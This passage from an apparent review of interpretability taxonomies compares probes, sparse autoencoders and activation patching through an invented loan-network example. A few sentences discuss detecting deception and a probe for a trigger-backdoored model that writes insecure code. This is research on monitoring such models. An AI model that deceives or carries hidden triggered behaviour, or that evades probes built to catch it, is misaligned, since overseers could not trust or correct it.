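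Gao and colleagues measured the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy that Rudin called a myth. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero led to smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights led to smaller circuits and better predictions. These results don't contradict Rudin's claim, which concerns structured data such as tables of incomes and debts, not code. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

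They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. Starting from a trained dense model, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. The sparse network is ante-hoc when used as the model itself and post-hoc when used to explain the dense one, as is also true of decision trees.

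### Studying how mechanisms form

Some researchers study how a network's internal mechanisms develop during training, usually by examining checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. Barez and colleagues report that induction heads, the attention heads that continue a phrase from earlier in the text, appear abruptly, just as the model gets much better at learning from its context. Bereska and Gavves hope that such work will show how deeply ingrained a capability such as deception is, and so how well it would withstand later safety training.

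Research on how models develop during training uses post-hoc tools, since a probe works on a checkpoint just as it does on a finished model. Bereska and Gavves list a study of the chess program AlphaZero as an example of probing, in a table row marked "post-hoc", although the study tracked how chess concepts emerged during training. Developmental work has its own heading in their survey of research but no row in the table.

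Reading checkpoints is post-hoc if the test is whether a method affects the model. However, the label does not reflect that this work explains a training run rather than a finished model. If the bank probed every checkpoint of its loan network, it might find that the network began to encode self-employment halfway through training, which no probe of the final network could show.

Barez and colleagues also cover experiments that alter training, which are harder to classify as ante-hoc or post-hoc. For example, the bank could retrain its network without the self-employed applicants to see whether the property still appeared. Retraining would change the network, as ante-hoc methods do, but would not make it any easier to read.

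## Which part of the network is studied

Researchers who analyse the inside of a network first have to choose which part to study, such as a layer, a neuron, a connection or a pattern across many neurons. Most XAI surveys did not sort methods by this choice, because LIME and other black-box methods don't require it. This choice is the main distinction that reviews of inner interpretability added.

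### Representations and hidden semantics in XAI surveys

Two XAI surveys came close to this distinction. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) separated explanations of how a network processes data from explanations of what information it contains, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues later adopted this division. One example in *Explaining Explanations* is ResNet, an image classifier that carries out about ten billion operations on a single image but has only about 100 layers. Studying the information passing through those layers is easier than following every operation.

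Gilpin and colleagues divide this work by how finely it cuts up the network:

- By layer: researchers test whether a layer's output is useful for a new task. In one case, they took an internal layer of a network trained to recognise objects, and a simple classifier could use its output to tell bird species apart.
- By unit: researchers generate an image that strongly activates a single neuron, or check how well the neuron picks out a concept that people have labelled.
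- By vector: researchers look for a direction across many neurons that matches a concept. TCAV, which does this for concepts that a user chooses, belongs here.

Later reviews use similar categories. But in 2018 the part of the taxonomy on representations contained few methods compared with the part on processing, where Gilpin and colleagues put LIME and decision trees that imitate a network. They thought this was mainly because explanations of representations are hard to evaluate.

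Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, use the term "hidden semantics" for making sense of hidden neurons or layers. It is one of their four types of explanation, along with examples, attribution and rules. One method of this type is network dissection, which compares the area of an image where a neuron is active with the area that people have marked as a concept, such as "car". (A "neuron" here is a filter that the network applies across the whole image.) If $M_k(x)$ is the area of image $x$ where neuron $k$ is strongly active, and $L_c(x)$ is the area marked as concept $c$, the neuron's score for the concept is

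$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

In a single image, the neuron might be active on 100 pixels and the car might cover 80, with 60 pixels in both areas. Together the two areas cover 120 pixels, so the score for that image is 60/120, or 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues have separate categories for hidden semantics and rules, a choice that Søgaard criticised and that scatters the methods for studying a network's internals. Their attribution category includes TCAV, and their rules category includes a method for finding the neurons that a network needs to classify one image. That method resembles the later search for circuits, but Zhang and colleagues considered its output more an activation pattern than a real explanation.

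### Weights, neurons, subnetworks and representations

Räuker and colleagues divide a network into four parts and use these as the main headings of their survey. Their second criterion is whether a method is intrinsic or post-hoc.

Weights are the smallest part of the network. In weight masking, a researcher trains a mask that switches off as many weights as possible while preserving the network's performance on one kind of input. If the bank did this for self-employed applicants, the remaining weights would be enough to assess those applicants. But many weights are "frivolous". Researchers can often remove most of a network's weights with little or no loss of performance, so a particular weight may do nothing that needs explaining.

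One way to study neurons is ablation, which means switching a neuron off and measuring what the network gets worse at. If only one neuron in an image classifier detects dogs, switching it off should make the classifier worse at recognising dogs. The best-known problem is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Neurons can also be redundant. If two neurons have the same function, switching off either one may change very little, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

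A subnetwork is a set of connected neurons and weights. In circuit analysis, researchers try to work out what a subnetwork does. Räuker and colleagues warn that many of the method's successes up to 2022 were on toy models and took intensive work by experts.

The last part is the latent representation, which is all of a layer's activations taken together as one list of numbers. One method for studying it is probing. A probe's success can be misleading, and so can its failure, because the probe may be too simple to find information that is there.

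Räuker and colleagues classify methods first by the part of the network studied, with engineers in mind. An engineer who wants to edit a network can work out what to change from knowing which weights a task depends on, but not from knowing that a method is post-hoc.

They also acknowledge that the scheme separates related methods. Continual learning, which keeps a network from forgetting old tasks, appears under both weights and neurons because one version makes particular weights specialise and the other adds new neurons for each new task. Many methods for subnetworks are applications of methods for weights or neurons. Weight masking, for example, is a method for weights that also yields a subnetwork, made up of the weights that remain.

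Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because the four parts are not separate pieces of a network. A neuron can belong to a subnetwork, and its activation is also one of the numbers in its layer's representation.

### Why neurons stopped being the natural unit

Early researchers often studied single neurons. Sharkey and colleagues connect this to the "neuron doctrine" in neuroscience, which holds that the individual neuron is the basic unit of the nervous system. Researchers found some neurons in language models that respond to sentiment or to French text, but they also kept finding neurons with more than one meaning. Rai and colleagues give the example of a neuron that could activate for both French and Base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits.

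The XAI literature showed signs of the same problem. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which Fong and Vedaldi found that image networks usually need several filters to encode one concept.

For example, suppose two neurons in the bank's loan network carry information about whether an applicant is self-employed and whether she has recently moved.

| Applicant | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 + neuron 2 | Neuron 1 − neuron 2 |
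|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-employed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Recently moved | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Neuron 1 responds to both properties, so it is polysemantic. Neuron 2 is no easier to interpret, since its activation is 0 for an applicant with neither property and for one with both. But the sum of the two activations depends only on whether the applicant is self-employed, and the difference depends only on whether she has moved. Each property has its own direction, and neither direction lines up with a single neuron.

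This network stores only two properties in two neurons, so their directions can be exactly perpendicular. With superposition, it would also store a third property, and any choice of directions would leave some interference.

Räuker and colleagues warn that interpretations of polysemantic neurons are more likely to be wrong or incomplete, and that attackers can exploit these neurons to fool a network. If the bank switched off neuron 1 to stop its network from penalising people who have moved, it would also change how the network treats the self-employed.

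Using larger parts of the network doesn't solve this, because attention heads are polysemantic too and a whole layer carries many properties at once. *Beyond Components* (2025) instead splits a single attention head into several directions and finds that they do different jobs, such as marking the start of a sequence or tracking which entity is important.

Reviewers therefore turned to directions and to the features that sparse autoencoders produce, and the word "feature" acquired more meanings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four within mechanistic interpretability: a neuron, a direction, an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and a node in a circuit. It attributes the ambiguity to disagreement about the right level of analysis.

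### Units in the model and units learned on top of it

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) organises its whole survey around this disagreement. A mediator is anything inside a network through which an input affects an output. Researchers can measure its importance by changing it and seeing how much the output changes, a quantity called the indirect effect.

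Mueller and colleagues ask whether each kind of mediator is native to the model or learned on top of it. A native unit is already in the network's computation, so a researcher can read its value directly. A direction usually isn't, because it is a weighted sum of neurons:

$$d=\alpha a_i+\beta a_j+\dots+b$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of two neurons, and the researcher has to find $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $b$. In the loan example, the direction for self-employment has $\alpha=\beta=1$ and $b=0$, and the researcher would have to train a probe or a sparse autoencoder to find these values.

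| Mediator | Native or learned | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full layer | Native | There are few of them, so even slow methods are affordable | Carries too many properties to explain much |
| Neuron | Native | Small, and easy to test one by one | Often polysemantic |
| Set of neurons | Native | Can capture a property spread over several neurons | Too many possible sets; polysemanticity remains |
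| Attention head | Native | Fewer than neurons; captures relations between tokens | Almost always polysemantic; other heads may compensate if a researcher removes it |
| Subspace not aligned with neurons | Learned | Can capture relations such as "greater than" | Takes a hypothesis, labelled data or a lot of computation to find |
| Direction not aligned with a neuron | Learned | Often has a single meaning | There are infinitely many to search |

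(A subspace is a set of directions taken together, such as a plane.)

The kind of mediator limits how researchers can search for the important ones. In a layer of 100 neurons, they can test each neuron in turn with 100 tests. The same layer has about $10^{30}$ possible sets of neurons, far too many to test, and infinitely many directions. To search for directions, researchers have to train, for example, a probe or a sparse autoencoder. Mueller and colleagues call the search supervised if it needs labels or a hypothesis, as with a probe, and unsupervised if it doesn't, as with a sparse autoencoder.

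Research on a model trained to play the board game Othello shows the risk of starting from a hypothesis. One group looked for a record of which squares held black pieces and which held white. Later work found that the model instead recorded whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, so a piece's label switched every turn.

Unsupervised methods have their own drawbacks. When researchers replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power, according to Sharkey and colleagues. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) also points out that the same activations can be broken down into features in more than one way. A feature may therefore partly reflect how the researcher trained the autoencoder,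 whereas a neuron is certain to be part of the network.

Learned units are harder to find than native ones, but they are no less real, because the network can rely on either kind. In the loan example, a neuron in the next layer could add neurons 1 and 2 together, and the network would then be using the self-employment direction itself. Some evidence favours learned units. Mueller and colleagues cite a comparison in which removing sparse features worked significantly better than removing neurons, though they say there is little evidence of this kind so far.

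Mueller and colleagues say the best mediator depends on the study. If researchers only want to know where in a model something happens, neurons, heads or layers may be enough. If they have a clear idea of how the model does a task, they can test that idea by looking for subspaces that match it. If they want to explain behaviour but have no hypothesis, directions found by unsupervised methods are a good starting point.

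Directions may not be the right unit either. Some language models represent the days of the week as seven points on a circle, which requires a plane instead of a single direction. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) proposes another unit, made by multiplying a vector for an item, such as "dog", with a vector for its role, such as "subject of the sentence". It still describes the choice of unit as a critical question for the field.

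### Features, circuits and universality

Rai and colleagues sort research by what researchers want to find out. They use three headings from Olah and colleagues (2020): features, circuits and universality. For each heading, they give beginners steps to follow.

A study of features can be targeted or open-ended. In a targeted study, the researcher starts with a guess, for example that a layer encodes whether a text is in French. She collects French and non-French texts, records the layer's activations on them and trains a probe to tell them apart. Gurnee and colleagues did this for 100 features in seven language models, limiting each probe to a few neurons. If such a probe is nearly always right when it answers "French" but misses many French texts, the neurons may encode something narrower, such as French nouns.

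In an open-ended study, the researcher wants to list everything a layer encodes. She collects evidence about each neuron or feature, such as the texts that activate it most, and then looks for a description that fits. In one study, people could mark a neuron as interpretable only if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

Tools for collecting evidence differ in what they can find. The logit lens, which shows what word a model would predict from an earlier layer, would probably miss a feature for French text. A model may use such a feature to complete "English translation for nourriture is" with "food", but "French" is not among the words it is about to predict.

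A circuit study has five steps, which Rai and colleagues illustrate with work by Wang and colleagues on GPT-2 Small, an early language model:

1. Choose a behaviour and a dataset. In a typical sentence, Mary and John go to a shop and John hands over a drink. The model had to name the person who receives it, "Mary".
2. Decide what counts as a part. Wang and colleagues used attention heads and the connections between them, and left out the model's other components.
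3. Find the parts that matter. By patching, they narrowed the model's 144 heads down to 26.
4. Work out what each part does. One head attended strongly to "Mary", so they guessed that it copies the name it attends to. In a test of heads of this kind, the name was among the five words they promoted most over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.
5. Check the circuit as a whole, for example by testing whether it can do the task without the rest of the model.

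Calling something a circuit doesn't specify what its parts are. Researchers have built circuits out of whole layers or the features of a sparse autoencoder. Some count the same attention head as several parts, one for each position in the text.

Universality is the extent to which different models, or the same model on different tasks, have similar features and circuits. To study it, researchers vary something such as a model's size, training data or random starting weights, repeat a feature or circuit study on each model, and compare the results. If circuits are universal, findings from small models could carry over to large ones. Otherwise, researchers will have to study each model separately.

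Results so far are mixed on whether different models learn the same circuits. Several models have induction heads, which continue repeated phrases. But two models trained from different random starts on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock) can develop quite different circuits.

Whether different networks learn the same features seems to depend on the unit compared. When Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from different random starts, only 1% to 5% of neurons were universal. Studies that compared sparse autoencoder features found high similarity, even between models with different architectures. Polysemanticity could explain the gap, because two networks might learn the same properties but mix them differently in their neurons. In the loan example, a second network could store self-employment as the difference between its two neurons and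 a recent move as their sum. Neither neuron would then match neuron 2 in the first network, even though both networks encode the same two facts.

The three headings are more like stages of a research programme than a single distinction, since universality is not a part of a network. Researchers find the features, work out how they connect, and see whether the results hold elsewhere. That order suits the beginners Rai and colleagues are writing for, but it is less useful for classifying methods, since the same tool can serve all three stages. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also presents features, circuits and universality as basic ideas, but sorts methods by scope, task and nature of analysis. It therefore classifies the part of the network studied separately, under scope, which runs from single neurons to attention heads and whole layers.

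### From components to roles, and from roles to components

Sharkey and colleagues divide research by where it starts. In reverse engineering, researchers break a network into components and try to find out what each one does. In concept-based work, they start with a role, such as representing whether an applicant is self-employed, and look for a component that fills it.

Reverse engineering can reveal things that nobody thought to look for. One small transformer learned modular addition by using a Fourier transform to turn the numbers into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect, and probably nobody would have trained a probe for it, because a probe can only find a concept that someone has defined well enough to label examples of it.

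A researcher who starts from components may not find the concept she needs. Sharkey and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on a language model's ordinary training text generally had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, but those trained on chats did. A researcher who wants to monitor refusals may find it more practical to start with that concept and labelled examples of it.

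The distinction resembles the one these reviews draw between targeted and open-ended feature studies. In a targeted study, researchers start with a role and look for the component that plays it, while in an open-ended study they start with components and try to identify their roles. Supervised and unsupervised searches differ in roughly the same way.

Circuit discovery combines both directions. Researchers choose a task that makes sense to people, which is a concept-based step, and then break down the network and interpret its parts. Sharkey and colleagues consider choosing the task this way a weakness if the aim is reverse engineering, because the network may not treat the task as a single thing. They cite evidence that a circuit can match a model's average performance on a task but poorly match its behaviour on individual examples.

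### Where the five methods belong

The table below classifies the five example methods under all six schemes. Some entries are the reviewers' own classifications, and the rest follow from the reviewers' definitions.

| Scheme | Small decision tree | LIME | Linear probe | Sparse autoencoder | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilpin and colleagues | Processing, if it imitates a network | Processing | Representation: layer or vector | Representation: vector | Processing or representation |
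| Zhang and colleagues | Rules | Attribution | Hidden semantics | Hidden semantics | Attribution or hidden semantics |
| Räuker and colleagues | Outside | Outside | Latent representations | Latent representations | Neurons or subnetworks |
| Rai and colleagues | Outside | Outside | Features, targeted | Features, open-ended; also circuits | Circuits |
| Mueller and colleagues | No mediator | No mediator | Learned direction, supervised search | Learned direction, unsupervised search | Any mediator; usually native ones, tested one by one |
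| Sharkey and colleagues | Outside | Outside | Roles to components | Components to roles | Either |

The later schemes do not cover the decision tree or LIME because neither involves choosing a part of a network. The probe is the easiest method to place, although its position in Gilpin and colleagues' scheme is somewhat uncertain because the probe's accuracy describes a whole layer, while its weights define a direction.

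A sparse autoencoder belongs in two places in Rai and colleagues' scheme, because researchers use it to find features and then use those features as the parts of a circuit. It can also fall on either side of Sharkey and colleagues' scheme. The bank would be going from components to roles if it trained a sparse autoencoder on its loan network and tried to describe every feature, but from a role to a component if it only searched the dictionary for a self-employment feature. Rai and colleagues list this second use as an alternative way to carry out a targeted study.

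Activation patching is the hardest to place. The bank could copy one neuron's activation from an approved applicant to a rejected one, or a whole layer's, or only the part that lies along the self-employment direction. Räuker and colleagues would put the first experiment under neurons, and also under subnetworks if it were part of a search for a circuit, although the procedure is the same each time and only the copied part changes. Mueller and colleagues handle this better by classifying the kind of mediator separately from the method of searching for it, so patching is one method that applies to many kinds of mediator.

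## Observation or intervention: sorting methods by the evidence they give

Researchers can study the third layer of the bank's loan network with a linear probe or a patching experiment, but the two methods give different kinds of evidence. Probing is observational because the researcher records activations without changing them, while patching is interventional because the researcher changes an activation and measures the effect on the output. If a probe detects information about self-employment in the third layer, the network may or may not use it. If changing the third layer's activation changes the decision, something in that layer affects the decision.

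Bereska and Gavves call the distinction between observation and intervention "causal nature" and put it in the first column of their table of eleven kinds of method. They label six kinds as observation: feature visualization, exemplar methods, probes, structured probes, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. They label activation patching, path patching, causal abstraction and hypothesis testing as intervention. Neither label fits intrinsic methods well, because these change the training. The column separates the methods much better than the phase column does.

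### Interventions on inputs

XAI surveys seldom use the distinction between observation and intervention as a main heading, although many of the methods they cover involve changing something. LIME, for example, deletes words from a text and measures the effect on the prediction. Mueller and colleagues count changes to a model's inputs as interventions. They say much early interpretability work intervened on inputs, while current work mostly intervenes on components inside the network. Sharkey and colleagues similarly describe input attribution as an attempt to measure the causal importance of inputs.

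The distinction between observation and intervention was probably of little use in the surveys. Someone who can only run a black-box model can't read its internal states, so they have to change its inputs to learn what it responds to. Whether a network uses the information it contains becomes a question only when someone looks inside. Samek and Müller had a category for perturbation but didn't contrast it with observation.

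LIME is hard to classify as observational or interventional. It deletes words from a text, such as "Posting", runs the classifier again on each altered version, and fits a linear model to the results. Mueller and colleagues call this linear model correlational, although the data behind it come from interventions. Sharkey and colleagues point out that altered inputs can be unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier may respond to them in unusual ways.

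### The indirect effect

Mueller and colleagues take the indirect effect, their measure of a mediator's importance, from causal mediation analysis. For an input $x$ and a mediator $z$, such as a neuron or a layer, they define it as

$$\mathrm{IE}(m;x;z,z_1,z_2)=m(x\mid z=z_1)-m(x\mid \mathrm{do}(z=z_2))$$

Here $m$ is a measure of the output, such as the probability of approving a loan. The mediator normally takes the value $z_1$ for this input, and the researcher replaces that value with $z_2$. The indirect effect is $m$ with the mediator at $z_1$ minus $m$ with the mediator at $z_2$. The value $z_2$ can come from an input with the opposite answer, be an average over many inputs, or be zero.

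In this invented example, two loan applicants differ only in how long they have lived at their address. The network gives the long-term resident a 0.80 probability of approval and the recent mover 0.30. An engineer copies the values of certain neurons from one applicant's run into the other's.

| Applicant | Neurons changed | Probability of approval | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent mover | None | 0.30 | |
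| Recent mover | P, to the resident's value | 0.70 | −0.40 |
| Recent mover | R, to the resident's value | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Long-term resident | None | 0.80 | |
| Long-term resident | P, to the mover's value | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Long-term resident | P and Q, to the mover's values | 0.35 | 0.45 |

For neuron P and the recent mover, the indirect effect is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, which is negative because the change raised the probability. The change also closed 80% of the gap between the two applicants, so P clearly affects the decision on the mover. Neuron R makes almost no difference.

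Copying P in the other direction lowers the resident's probability by only 0.05. Both results make sense if P and Q each carry information about the address and either one is enough for approval. Bereska and Gavves explain that copying activations from a run that shows a behaviour into one that doesn't identifies components that are sufficient to restore it, while copying in the opposite direction identifies components that are necessary for it. By these tests, P is sufficient for most of the effect but not necessary.

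The two tests together still don't show that P represents years at address. P might carry a general estimate of risk that another part of the network computed from the address. The experiment also can't reveal anything about what the two applicants share, such as their income. Sharkey and colleagues make this point with prompts about the capitals of France and Italy. Patching between them shows which components matter for choosing "Rome" over "Paris", but not which ones make the answer a city.

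The result also depends on the replacement value. If P is never close to zero for real applicants, setting it to zero could disrupt the network in ways unrelated to addresses. Bereska and Gavves therefore favour replacement values taken from other inputs, which keep the activations closer to normal.

### Testing what a probe has found

A probe can supply the target for an intervention. A researcher can remove the part of an activation $h$ that lies along the probe's direction $w$:

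$$\tilde h=h-\frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

In the earlier example with two neurons, the activation for an applicant who was self-employed and had recently moved was (2, 0), and the direction for self-employment was (1, 1). The formula subtracts (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1), the activation for someone who has recently moved but is not self-employed. If the network now makes a different decision, it was using the information about self-employment.

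Barez and colleagues also describe patching along the probe's direction. The bank could replace the part of a salaried applicant's activation that lies along $w$ with the same part from a self-employed applicant's activation. If the decision shifts towards the one the network makes for self-employed people, the information in that direction is enough to influence the decision. Patching tests whether the information can produce the behaviour, while removal tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Both methods require the researcher to choose which layer to change, and a poor choice can hide a real effect.

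### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied the removal test to BERT, an early language model trained to predict hidden words. They chose six properties, including a word's part of speech and whether it begins a phrase. Removing one direction is often not enough, because a new probe may still find the property in what remains. They therefore trained a probe, removed its directions, trained another on the result, and repeated this until a probe did hardly better than guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations from BERT's last layer to the step that predicts words.

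The experiment had two controls. Removing any information might harm the model, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. To check that they had removed the right information, they gave the model the correct labels for the property and retrained the prediction step. If accuracy recovered, losing that property was enough to explain the damage.

The table gives their results as percentages, apart from the number of directions.

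| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before removal | After removing random directions | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 585 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, basic | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
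| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probes could read the basic part of speech and the start of a phrase from the activations. But removing the part of speech cut the accuracy of word prediction by 32 percentage points, while removing phrase starts slightly improved it. High probe accuracy for a property therefore doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance for word prediction, though six cases are too few to rule out a correlation.

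"Amnesic Probing" concludes that grammatical relations are important to BERT, but this result is less convincing because removing 738 random directions, as a control, did almost as much damage as removing the 738 chosen ones. Removing that many leaves very little of the activation. Giving back the correct labels restored accuracy to only 74%, which suggests that the removal had erased other information as well.

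The result for phrases also applies only to the last layer. BERT could have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needed them there. The input in these tests also included the word BERT was predicting, which is why accuracy started at 94%. With the word hidden, accuracy started at about 58%, and removing information about phrase starts lowered it by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions. When the researchers edited earlier layers instead, phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle of the network.

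The tests with hidden words also showed what BERT uses parts of speech for, which a probe's accuracy could not have revealed. Without part-of-speech information, BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In one sentence, it replaced "and" with "rotate".

Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure removes only information that a linear probe can find, and that it may also remove related properties. Barez and colleagues add that unchanged performance doesn't prove the information was unused, since the model may have the same information elsewhere or another way to produce the behaviour.

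### When observation is enough

Some uses of a probe don't depend on whether the model uses the property the probe detects. One example is detecting hidden behaviour in the model trained to write insecure code in 2024. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers built one such probe without any examples of insecure code. The researchers recorded the model's activations when it answered "yes" or "no" to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference between the two averages as the probe's direction. A reliable correlation was enough because the aim was to flag dangerous behaviour.

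This may have been an unusually easy case. The detector's builders thought it worked because the activations with and without the trigger were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. Sharkey and colleagues accept correlations that also hold for the new inputs a probe will be used on, but warn that probes can easily pick up accidental ones. They add that a detector might not distinguish between a model that recognises deception in a text and one that is being deceptive. Such a detector would raise false alarms, but could still catch deceptive models.

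### Two criteria for mechanistic work

Barez and colleagues use causal evidence to define their subject. For them, mechanistic analysis has to meet two criteria:

- Engagement with model internals: the researcher studies intermediate representations, components or learned parameters, and not only inputs and outputs.
- Causal claims: the researcher intervenes, for example by patching activations or switching components off, and establishes cause and effect instead of only a correlation.

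The first criterion is close to the question of access, and the second is the distinction between observation and intervention. A method can meet one criterion without the other, as the table below shows for the five example methods. The last column gives the labels from Bereska and Gavves's table.

| Method | Engages with internals | What the researcher changes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree, used directly | Yes | Nothing | Not listed |
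| LIME | No | Inputs | Not listed |
| Linear probe | Yes | Nothing | Observation |
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes | Nothing | Observation |
| Activation patching | Yes | Activations | Intervention |

Only activation patching meets both criteria as it stands. The decision tree is a special case, because a reader can work out what would happen if an applicant's income were higher just by following a different branch. Researchers can't read the effects of a change from a neural network in this way, so they need experiments.

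The logit lens falls between observation and intervention. Barez and colleagues call it correlational, but Sharkey and colleagues say it measures an activation's direct effect on the output, excluding what later layers do with it. The network's final output step is simple enough that researchers can calculate this direct effect without an experiment, but they need an intervention to find the rest of the effect.

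Barez and colleagues also arrange families of methods on a spectrum from correlational to causal. Behavioural tests establish what a model does, attribution and probing locate the relevant information, and mechanistic analysis shows how the computation produces the behaviour. The spectrum is a useful guide to how much of the computation each family explains, but a less reliable guide to whether its evidence is causal. If the bank changes only the years at address on an application and the decision changes, it has causal evidence about that input. Training a probe involves no such experiment, even though probing is closer to the causal end of the spectrum.

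### The disputed place of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are the hardest case for a definition based on causal claims. Bereska and Gavves list them as observational and Mueller and colleagues call them correlational, but they are central to mechanistic interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues describe the family of methods that includes them as the field's most popular way of breaking down a network without labels.

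Barez and colleagues give sparse autoencoders as an example of a mechanistic method, although training one and naming its features meets only the first of their criteria. In the same comparison, they count probes as mechanistic only with a causal intervention, but do not require one for sparse autoencoders.

Mueller and colleagues trace the problem to two meanings of "mechanism". In research on causality, a mechanism is a chain of causes leading to an effect. Work on mechanistic interpretability often uses a looser definition, under which any attempt to reverse-engineer a network counts as mechanistic. Sparse autoencoders fit the looser definition better, but Sharkey and colleagues question even this fit, because an autoencoder breaks down the activations entering and leaving a network's mechanisms, while the mechanisms themselves lie in the network's parameters and architecture.

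Sparse autoencoders can find features for causal methods to test. Barez and colleagues cover descriptive methods in depth because these often supply the targets for interventions, and Bereska and Gavves recommend separating features with an autoencoder and then testing them by patching. This is a good reason to include sparse autoencoders in a review of mechanistic interpretability. But it doesn't justify putting them in a different family from probes, which also supply targets, as amnesic probing shows.

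Barez and colleagues suggest three tests of whether a feature matters to the model's behavior. Suppose the bank's autoencoder has a feature that is active mainly for self-employed applicants. The feature is necessary if switching it off stops the network from treating these applicants differently, and sufficient if switching it on for a salaried applicant makes the network treat her as self-employed. It is specific if neither change affects anything else, such as how the network handles debt.

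A feature can fail the first test even if the network does use the property. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for words starting with "S" is inactive for the word "short" because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed part of its role. Switching off the general feature would miss some of the cases it seems to cover.

Researchers usually evaluate a sparse autoencoder partly by intervening on the network, replacing its activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, as they did with GPT-4. This tests all the autoencoder's features together, so a good result doesn't show that any particular feature affects the output. Still, the label "observation" fits how researchers train an autoencoder better than how they evaluate and use it.

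### Effects, mechanisms and control

A causal effect only partly explains a behaviour. Barez and colleagues consider the claim that an intervention changes a behaviour much weaker than the claim that someone has identified the mechanism. An engineer who tested only neuron P on the recent mover would know that it affects the decision, but would miss neuron Q and wouldn't know how the network computes either neuron's value.

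Tests of whole circuits have the same problem on a larger scale. A circuit is necessary if removing it weakens the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when researchers replace the activations everywhere else. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60% to 80% of the behaviour's variance. The rest may come from components that handle unusual cases or duplicate the circuit's function.

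They also warn that confirming a mechanism doesn't guarantee reliable control. If the bank wanted to stop its network from favouring long-term residents, it could fix P at the mover's value for everyone. In the invented example, this would lower the resident's probability of approval only from 0.80 to 0.75, because Q would still carry the information. Fixing both neurons would work much better for this pair of applicants, but could change decisions about other people if the neurons also carry other properties.

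Researchers can also gain some control over a model's behaviour without understanding the mechanism behind it. Barez and colleagues describe work in which researchers found a direction that made a language model more or less likely to refuse requests. They compared average activations and tested which layer and position worked best. Adding this direction to the activations changed the model's behaviour but didn't explain what normally determines whether the model refuses.

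## Audience, form and purpose as categories

Some XAI surveys also classify explanations by form, audience and purpose, because a method's scope, the access it needs and the evidence it gives don't determine whether a particular person can use the result. The reviews of inner interpretability by Räuker, Sharkey and Barez cover purpose extensively but form and audience much less.

### One explanation in five forms

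Vilone and Longo list five formats for an explanation: numerical, rule-based, textual, visual and mixed. Their 2021 follow-up, *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, makes format a main category. According to Speith, they thought other authors had neglected format, even though a format that suits one group may not suit another. For example, they consider numbers better for experts than for laypeople.

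Suppose the bank refuses a loan to a self-employed applicant who has recently moved. In the earlier example, LIME gave such applicants a weight of −0.45 for years at address. The bank could tell her the reason in any of the five formats:

- Numerical: years at address −0.45, debt −0.10, income +0.05.
- Visual: a bar chart of the three weights.
- Textual: "We refused your application mainly because you moved recently."
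- Rules: "If the applicant is self-employed and has lived at the address for less than two years, refuse."
- Mixed: the bar chart with the sentence underneath.

The rule contains a threshold and a condition about employment, neither of which can be derived from the three weights. The bank would need another method to find them, so choosing a format can also mean choosing a method.

An explanation's format is a poor guide to how the method works. In Speith's comparison, Vilone and Longo label integrated gradients and DeepLIFT visual, SHAP numerical and LIME mixed, although all four score parts of an input. Speith adds two formats: arguments, which set out what counted for and against a decision, and models, for methods that produce a simpler model that another method must present. He also notes that text may take too long to read when a decision is urgent.

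### Who receives the explanation

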